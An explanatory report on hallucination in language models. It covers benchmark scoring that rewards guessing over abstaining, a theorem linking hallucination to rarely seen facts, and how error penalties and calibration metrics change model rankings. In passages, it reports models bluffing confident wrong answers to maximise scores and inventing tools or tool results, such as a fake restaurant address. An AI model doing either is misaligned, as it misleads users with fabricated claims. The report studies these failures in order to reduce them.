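# Training and selecting AI models for calibrated uncertainty rather than size alone

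## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Developers mostly compare models by their size and by the share of test questions they answer correctly, but neither measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have replied "I don't know". Several groups have therefore proposed that models also be trained and chosen based on how closely their confidence matches their results and how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining (declining to answer).

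Two OpenAI models illustrate the choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran both on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. Ranking the two by correct answers puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the same pattern in an earlier run, with 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini, and 22% right and 26% wrong for the newer model. The gap in correct answers came at least partly from guessing. When Kalai and his co-authors told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly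 higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

Buyers still face the same choice among much stronger models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, revised its factual test in October 2026. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) is 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it.

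### One set of 100 questions

An invented example keeps the terms apart. Suppose two models, Bold and Careful, each face the same 100 questions.

| | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 4 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% (36 of 40) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include abstentions and partly right answers.

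The term "hallucination rate" is confusing because OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for what the table calls the error rate. The two measures can differ widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first version of the Artificial Analysis test, reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. The model had answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its error rate was about 49% (81% of the remaining 61%).

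One of these measures can also improve while another gets worse. If a new version of Careful attempts ten of the questions it used to skip and gets five right, its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but its error rate also rises, from 10% to 15%. If its developer instead adds a great deal of knowledge, the new version might get 80 questions right, get 8 wrong and abstain on 12. It would answer far more questions correctly and make fewer errors, but a buyer who looked only at its hallucination rate would reject it. That rate would double from 20% to 40%, because its errors would be 8 of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 10 of 50 before.

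Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. The model's output may include this probability, in words or digits, or an engineer may compute it from the model's internal scores. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Careful assigns 90% confidence to 40 of its 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 70% confidence to the other 20, of which 14 are right. Careful is perfectly calibrated on this set, although ten of its answers are false. Bold assigns 95% confidence to all 96 of its answers, but only 62.5% of them are right, so it is overconfident by 32.5 percentage points.

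### Why size and benchmark scores carry so much weight

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The largest current models have more than a trillion. The count matters to developers because it largely determines how much memory and computation a model needs, and because larger models hold more facts. Among models whose parameters are public, Jackson and his colleagues found a clear positive association between size and accuracy. The count is a less reliable guide to general ability. Willison (2026) noted in an August weblog post that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on a widely used index of overall capability.

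A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Benchmarks give developers an easy, repeatable way to compare designs. Kalai and his co-authors point out that developers in effect optimise these scores when they select data, architectures and training algorithms. A benchmark that ignores the difference between an error and an abstention therefore affects those choices as well as the final ranking.

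Buyers use the scores more loosely. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 data scientists, managers, policymakers and others at the City of Amsterdam about how they select models. Even technical staff struggled to say what a raw score meant for their own project. They also said that seeing such scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model and overlook others that might serve equally well. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, found that eight computer science researchers distrusted leaderboards but still consulted them as rough aids. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven wanted leaderboards to show costs. Both samples are small, and each comes largely from one institution. They suggest that leaderboards influence buyers less than developers, so a change in scoring may affect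 developers more.

### Three places to intervene

Kalai and his co-authors would start by changing how benchmarks are scored. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose to subtract points for errors and to state the scoring rule in the question itself, a format they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right; if it loses three times as many, the threshold is 75%. A model that performs well across several penalties can adjust its caution to the stakes. They want the main existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but they argue that a good result on one of them matters little if the model scores lower on the many tests that reward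 guessing. Their plan prescribes no training method and relies on developers to find one once caution no longer lowers their leaderboard rankings.

Others train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that score. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, while a wrong answer at 10% confidence earns −0.01. The model can therefore still guess, but it loses more points for a wrong guess when it claims to be confident. It answers every question, and users decide how much confidence they require before acting on an answer.

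Developers would make this change during reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for good outputs. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, would be riskier to change. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM's online magazine, Think, that treating "I don't know" more leniently during pretraining might reduce overall performance, since researchers do not fully understand why it works so well.

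The broadest version of the proposal comes from *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev by the developer Oliver Shrimpton. He argues that models should be trained and selected for raw capability, calibration or hallucination rate, and computational efficiency together, and he calls the three a trilemma. The post is one person's opinion, supported by published hallucination rates and a single coding question put to two models, and its sizes for closed models are his own estimates. It adds a point that the research papers mostly leave out, that a buyer has to consider all three in the same purchase.

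### How hard the three-way trade-off is

Strictly, a trilemma means that nobody can have all three, and some methods do fit that description. Kalai's group tested a simple check in which a model answers a question twice, the same model judges in a third call whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell from about 28% to about 9%, and accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models in the test also lost accuracy. The check improves reliability but loses some correct answers, and it needs three model calls instead of one.

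Training can improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, Damani and his colleagues compared their reward with the usual one for correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the old, while accuracy was 62.1% against 63.0%. Calibration also doesn't seem to require a large model. OpenAI argues that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some experimental support, reporting that models with about 4 billion parameters can reach calibration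 comparable to that of frontier models.

Among models on the market, reliability has nonetheless tended to cost more. Jackson and his colleagues found that net scores rose with the cost of running their test, with exceptions such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which beat several considerably more expensive models. Cost also depends on more than size. In the Amsterdam evaluation, OLMo 2 32B, a mid-sized model, used a disproportionate amount of energy for its quality because it wrote such long answers. Capability, calibration and cost trade off against one another in many current products, but no result here shows that they must, so "trilemma" is too strong a word.

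### What calibration does not measure

Calibration is a separate property from accuracy. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on multiple-choice questions. One answered 95.7% correctly and the other 95.0%, but the slightly less accurate model was much better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 0.039, compared with 0.123 for the other model. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, so good calibration alone cannot show that a model rarely hallucinates.

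Calibration is also different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If Bold keeps its 96 answers and reports 62.5% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the 36 wrong answers. If it instead reports 30% on each correct answer and 20% on each wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a user can remove every error by discarding answers below 25%. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

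Real methods can also be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Damani and his colleagues computed confidence for one model's HotpotQA answers in several ways. The average probability of the words in the answer separated right from wrong fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but had a calibration error of 0.36. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, had a calibration error of only 0.10 but separated right from wrong barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). In *HalluScan* (2026), which compares six ways of detecting hallucinations, the best-calibrated method ranked fourth at separating true answers from false ones. A user who wants to filter answers may need a different method than a user who wants to weigh risks.

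Honesty is different from calibration. Samson and colleagues use "honesty" to mean whether a model acknowledges that it cannot or should not answer, and they tested it with 530 Dutch prompts that contained false premises, lacked necessary information or otherwise lay beyond a model's limits. GPT-5 scored highest of all the models for factual knowledge (0.76) and lowest for honesty (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. The team ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, so GPT-5 may do better in ordinary use. A model could be well calibrated on answerable questions and still accept a false premise. Honesty in the everyday sense also differs from calibration, because a model that faithfully reports an internal estimate of 90% is honest about the estimate even when the right figure is 60%.

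### The model that never answers

Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, said in remarks reported by IBM Think that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. On the invented test, such a model's error rate, hallucination rate and accuracy would all be 0%.

Her concern applies to real rankings. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the October 2026 test, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. Net score is a partial safeguard, because a model that answers nothing scores zero. When Jackson and his colleagues published the first version, a score of zero would have placed fourth among 36 models, though every actual model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The top score is now 54, and zero is no longer competitive.

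A model that never answers becomes competitive again when the penalty for errors rises. At penalties of three and nine points per wrong answer, all four frontier models that Kalai's group tested scored below zero without the consistency check, so a silent model would have beaten them. Preferring silence to these models is sensible for advice about the load limit of a lift but absurd for help with a crossword. Soule asks for rewards and evaluations that help place a model between the two extremes, which is close to what Kalai and his co-authors propose. The penalty is hard to set because the same model may serve both kinds of user.

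## Why standard training and scoring reward guessing

Few chatbots fail by declining to answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a question about where the abbreviation came from.

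Kalai and his co-authors trace such answers to two stages of development. They argue that pretraining leads a model to make up facts it had no way to learn, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training could correct this, but developers judge the results with tests that can award a point for a guess and never award one for abstaining. A theorem supports the claim about pretraining, while the claim about later training rests on a very short proof and an assumption about how developers respond to test scores, which is harder to check.

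### Generating valid text and recognising it

The theorem relates generating valid statements to the easier task of labeling a given statement as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues turn the language model itself into a classifier and prove that its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements. So a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also generate falsehoods.

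The construction starts with a finite set of plausible texts, some of them valid and the rest errors. The training text contains only valid ones. The model assigns a probability to every text in the set, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors. In the classification test, half of the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid texts, the result is:

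error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| cut-off and the share of the source text that does.

The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes. The first is accepting an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it with more than twice the probability it has in the test. The second is rejecting a valid text that lies below the cut-off. The share of the model's output below the cut-off is within δ of the share of source text there, so if much of the source text lies there, much of the output must too. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

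A birthday example shows how large the terms are. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone the training text doesn't mention, and that sources on birthdays always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, slightly below the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The model gives no reply a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

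Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that a model can learn, so the same inequality allows very low error rates on them. OpenAI illustrates the contrast with pet photographs, which a program can learn to sort into cats and dogs but not by the pets' birthdays.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised an estimator that can be used to gauge how many birthdays a training corpus lacks, even though nobody can list them. The share of observations that have appeared exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears there only once. About 20% of further mentions from the same source would then concern people the corpus doesn't cover. A model that imitates the source would still supply dates for those people, and nearly all of the dates would be wrong.

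Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear only once in the training data the singleton rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The singleton rate serves only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data. The errors that the theorem counts come from these missing birthdays, and the model may well reproduce a birthday it saw once.

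With N training examples, the floor on the error rate for birthdays is the singleton rate minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the floor is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so there is no floor. The 20% figure therefore applies to very large collections of facts, which is what developers train on. The group also proved that the floor cannot be much higher, because an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of roughly the singleton rate.

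### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training text contains. They expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The singleton result also requires facts to be unrelated, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. It doesn't apply to facts that a model can partly infer, such as a person's native language when the text gives their birthplace.

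An earlier theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstentions. It also defined truth only by the training source, so, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer version allows any division of texts into valid ones and errors, so errors can be defined as statements that are false in the ordinary sense.

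Cleaning the training text and adding many examples of "I don't know" does not remove the floor, because the theorem already assumes clean text and allows any number of abstentions in it. Writers presumably abstain when they don't know the answer, so a model that imitates them can learn how often people abstain without learning where its own gaps are.

The result depends most on δ being small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually occurs. If a model puts more of its output above the cut-off than the source does, scaling those probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. At a minimum, no such improvement remains, so δ is zero. This reasoning requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, and real training only approaches a minimum. A model can also have a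 δ of zero without having learned anything, for example by giving every text the same probability. Kalai and his co-authors report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between hallucinations, one-off facts and calibration.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A small δ is itself a weak form of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues write that models which don't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". The theorem concerns how closely generated text matches the source, while the proposal to train for calibration concerns how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy, so the theorem is not an argument against that training.

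The unknown birthday shows how the two meanings differ. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. But its δ is 1, the worst possible match to its source, because the source always gives a date. The bound then no longer rules anything out. Another model might pick a date at random and state 0.3% confidence. It would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so its stated confidence would be almost exactly right. Users could safely ignore its answer, or the developer could hide answers with such low confidence.

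A pretrained model that matches its training data must therefore make errors, but later training can move it away from that data. The September 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the extreme example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never hallucinates, the preprint calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training.

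### Why a guess cannot lose

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give better answers, a stage known as post-training. Methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback have reduced hallucinations. Kalai and his co-authors attribute many of the remaining hallucinations to how tests are scored.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, while an abstention scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that at least one possible answer always has a probability above zero, because some answer must be correct and the number of possible answers is finite. Abstaining is therefore never the best reply, however little the model knows.

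A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays gets about three right and 997 wrong, yet accuracy scoring ranks it above a model that abstains on all of them. The reward for guessing is much larger on multiple-choice tests. In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) calculates expected scores on four long-standing benchmarks. Random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage. On the other two, which test programming and school arithmetic, an attempt earns at least as much as declining to answer. Ravikumar also cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model can earn the point by repeating the mistake and gets nothing for declining.

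The two OpenAI models compared earlier illustrate this on SimpleQA. The table adds their abstention rates and GPT-5-mini's results when Kalai's group told it to always guess.

| Model and run | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

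Some of the difference between the first two models in OpenAI's figures may come from differences in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2026 run by testing the same model under two instructions. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct.

### How common this scoring is

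Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam to find out how widely benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 software problems, gives zero to both a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

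The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. On other tests, judge models sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which gives models another incentive to bluff.

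The survey is small, and the group chose the leaderboards itself. It covers mid-2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The wider HELM collection also includes some tests on which "unknown" is the right answer, and the net score from Artificial Analysis can reward caution on at least one prominent test.

It is less clear how strongly developers respond to these incentives. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, evidently accepting the lower score in exchange for far fewer errors. The proof shows that guessing raises accuracy, but not how much of a released model's guessing comes from its developer's pursuit of accuracy.

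### What post-training does to calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed an early sign that post-training can harm calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU and compared the probability of each answer with how often it was correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was less so. Learning to abstain can't explain the loss, because the only possible answers were A, B, C and D. The result therefore doesn't support a hopeful reading based on the theorem, under which a model has to move away from the source text to stop producing errors.

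*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to identifying the cause. It compares a pretrained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with a version that had also learned from example answers and a third that had then gone through direct preference optimisation. This last step trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation, which fits the argument about δ, is that pretraining and learning from examples both use a proper scoring rule, while preference optimisation does not. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected result when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

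Further training doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. The training objective probably matters more than whether a model is trained further. Damani and his colleagues, for example, found that models were poorly calibrated after training that rewarded correctness alone.

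### Arithmetic training and invented tools

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of the incentive argument, because its reward is often the same right-or-wrong score that benchmarks use. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied how such training affects a model's use of tools, meaning outside functions such as a weather lookup. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool, leaving the model with no tools in one task and only an irrelevant one in the other. They counted it as a hallucination if the model pretended to have the missing tool, invented its result or misused the irrelevant tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, claimed to have looked up a restaurant with a tool that didn't exist and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

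The team then trained this model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, without using any tools. As the model's arithmetic improved, its hallucination rate rose on both tool tasks.

Ravikumar attributes the rise to the reward. A reply to an arithmetic problem earns nothing unless it contains the right number, so the model learns to always give an answer, even to requests it cannot fulfil. If so, the scoring argument applies to training too. Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests this explanation is incomplete. They trained two versions of the same model on tool tasks with identical data and rewards. One had to write out its reasoning before acting, while the other acted directly.

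| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Reasoning, and not only the reward, seems to raise the no-tool rate. The rate rose by about 7 points in the version trained without reasoning and by 55 points in the version trained with it. If the reward alone were responsible, the two increases should have been similar. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, without any new training, also raised that model's rate from 5.1% to 8.8%.

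The experiment doesn't rule out the reward as a partial cause. The version that reasoned also learned its task much better, so the same reward had changed its behaviour more. Yin's team ran the comparison only on tool tasks, so we don't know whether arithmetic training without reasoning would have done any harm. When they trained the reasoning version to prefer admitting that a tool was missing, its no-tool hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, though its task reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. What developers reward therefore affects how often a model invents a tool, even if it isn't the only influence.

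### Hallucinations the argument leaves unexplained

The singleton rate does not explain why models invented tools in Yin's study, because their instructions contained the information they needed. Nor does it explain why models miscount letters. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts the model answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. Models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can therefore prevent counting errors, even though it seems to make models more likely to invent tools.

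Kalai and his co-authors attribute letter-counting errors to a poor model, and the general inequality still covers such cases. If no setting of a model's parameters lets it separate valid statements from errors, its misclassification rate stays high, and so must its error rate. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicted each word from only the two before it. It had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two words it used, "out of", don't indicate which is right, so on an equal mix of "she" and "he" sentences it had to be wrong at least half the time.

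The preprint lists other causes of error that have little to do with rare facts. Some tasks, such as decrypting a message, require more computation than any model can perform. Unusual questions can also mislead a model, and it may repeat falsehoods from its training text. Better scoring could still encourage a model to abstain in these cases if it can recognise them.

Invented references are the hardest case for the theory to explain. Books and articles tend to appear repeatedly in training text, in catalogues, on authors' web pages and in other works' citations. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented ones have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it doesn't contradict their theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation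 is plausible but after the fact, because they did not measure how well any current model can represent a list of publications. A better test would compare models' error rates on references and birthdays that appear equally often in their training text.

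## Choosing how to score answers, errors and abstentions

A test stops rewarding blind guesses once the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. Its designer has to decide how large to make the penalty, whether to tell the model about it, and whether to ask for a confidence level with each answer.

### From an error penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

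p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

points. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The confidence threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L), and a designer who starts from a threshold can recover the penalty as L = t/(1 − t).

The table shows four common penalties. Its last two columns give the total scores of the invented models Bold (60 right, 36 wrong, 4 abstentions) and Careful (50 right, 10 wrong, 40 abstentions).

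| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | −48 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −264 | −40 |

Careful scores higher than Bold once L exceeds about 0.38, so even a mild penalty reverses their order. A model scores above zero exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than t. Careful gets 83% of its attempts right, so it beats a model that always abstains up to a penalty of 5.

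Careful could also score higher by adjusting to the penalty. It has 90% confidence in 40 of its answers and 70% in the other 20. At L = 3, withholding those 20 would raise its score from 20 to 24.

OpenAI's September 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

A designer who dislikes negative marks can give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the two rank models identically. Kalai and colleagues use the version with credit for abstaining because they find its incentive easier to understand. If an abstention earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Ravikumar generalises this to any three rewards that put a correct answer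 above an abstention and an abstention no lower than an error. The threshold is then

t = (abstention − error) / (correct − error)

and two sets of rewards with the same threshold always rank models in the same order. Choosing the rewards therefore amounts to choosing one number.

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, in a paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. Examiners have used it too. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams use or have used penalties for wrong answers, or an equivalent, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The exams' instructions state the marking scheme.

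### Setting the penalty

For a single application, L is how much worse an error is than an abstention, divided by how much better a correct answer is than an abstention. For example, a company's chatbot might pass a question to an employee whenever it abstains, at a cost of £4. A correct answer costs nothing, and a wrong one costs £16 to put right. An error is then £12 worse than an abstention and a correct answer is £4 better, so L is 3 and the threshold is 75%. If staff shortages raise the cost of an abstention to £8, both differences are £8 and the threshold drops to 50%. The right penalty therefore depends on what happens after an abstention as well as on the harm an error does.

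The designer of a general benchmark cannot do this calculation, because people with very different stakes may ask the same question. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers is compatible with that ranking.

OpenAI concludes in its preprint that matching penalties to real harms is impractical for a general test. It proposes stating the confidence threshold in each question, and argues that grading is then objective even if the thresholds are arbitrary or random. A model that adapts to the stated threshold could score best at every threshold, whereas if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best for every user unless it is always right.

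Ravikumar proposes publishing results across a range of penalties for wrong answers so that readers can choose the one that suits them. He rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, four of which appear below. These models weren't told about a penalty when they answered, so changing it affects only their scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 (rank of 8) | Score at L = 2 (rank of 8) |
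|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |

GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth at both penalties. Claude 3 Sonnet came first at L = 2 with fewer than 6% of the questions right, because it attempted only a quarter of them. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, and a ranking of such scores mostly reflects how often each model abstained. A designer should include some penalties low enough for good models to score above zero. On these results, four of the eight would have beaten a model that always abstained at thresholds below 38%.

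### Scoring a stated confidence

A test can instead require an answer to every question along with a confidence, and leave the threshold to whoever uses the answers. Let q be the stated confidence and y the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four measures are common:

- Brier score = the average of (q − y)²
- Log score = the average of −ln q for correct answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones
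- Expected calibration error (ECE) = the sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|
- AUROC = P(a correct answer has higher q than a wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Lower is better for the first three and higher is better for AUROC. The measures rank three hypothetical models differently, though each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A always reports 90% confidence and model B always reports 60%. Model C reports 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and reports 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

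| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Log score | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Total at L = 3, counting only answers above 75% confidence | −60 | 0 | 30 |

C's AUROC comes from comparing each of its 60 correct answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 750. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or about 0.81.

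ECE separates A from the other two but gives B and C the same perfect score. Yet someone who needs 75% confidence before acting can use none of B's answers but 50 of C's, 45 of which are right. The Brier score, the log score and the total at L = 3 all rank C first.

### Why ECE alone is a poor target

Any model can reach an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as B does. If C's developer retrained it to report 60% each time, its ECE would stay at zero, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24.

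The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected Brier score for a stated confidence q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p. The second doesn't depend on q, but it is small when p is close to 0 or 1. The score therefore rewards a model for giving calibrated probabilities and for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. A loses 0.09 (0.30 squared) through miscalibration and 0.24 because it doesn't separate its answers. B loses only the 0.24. The log score is also proper, so either score can serve as a training reward.

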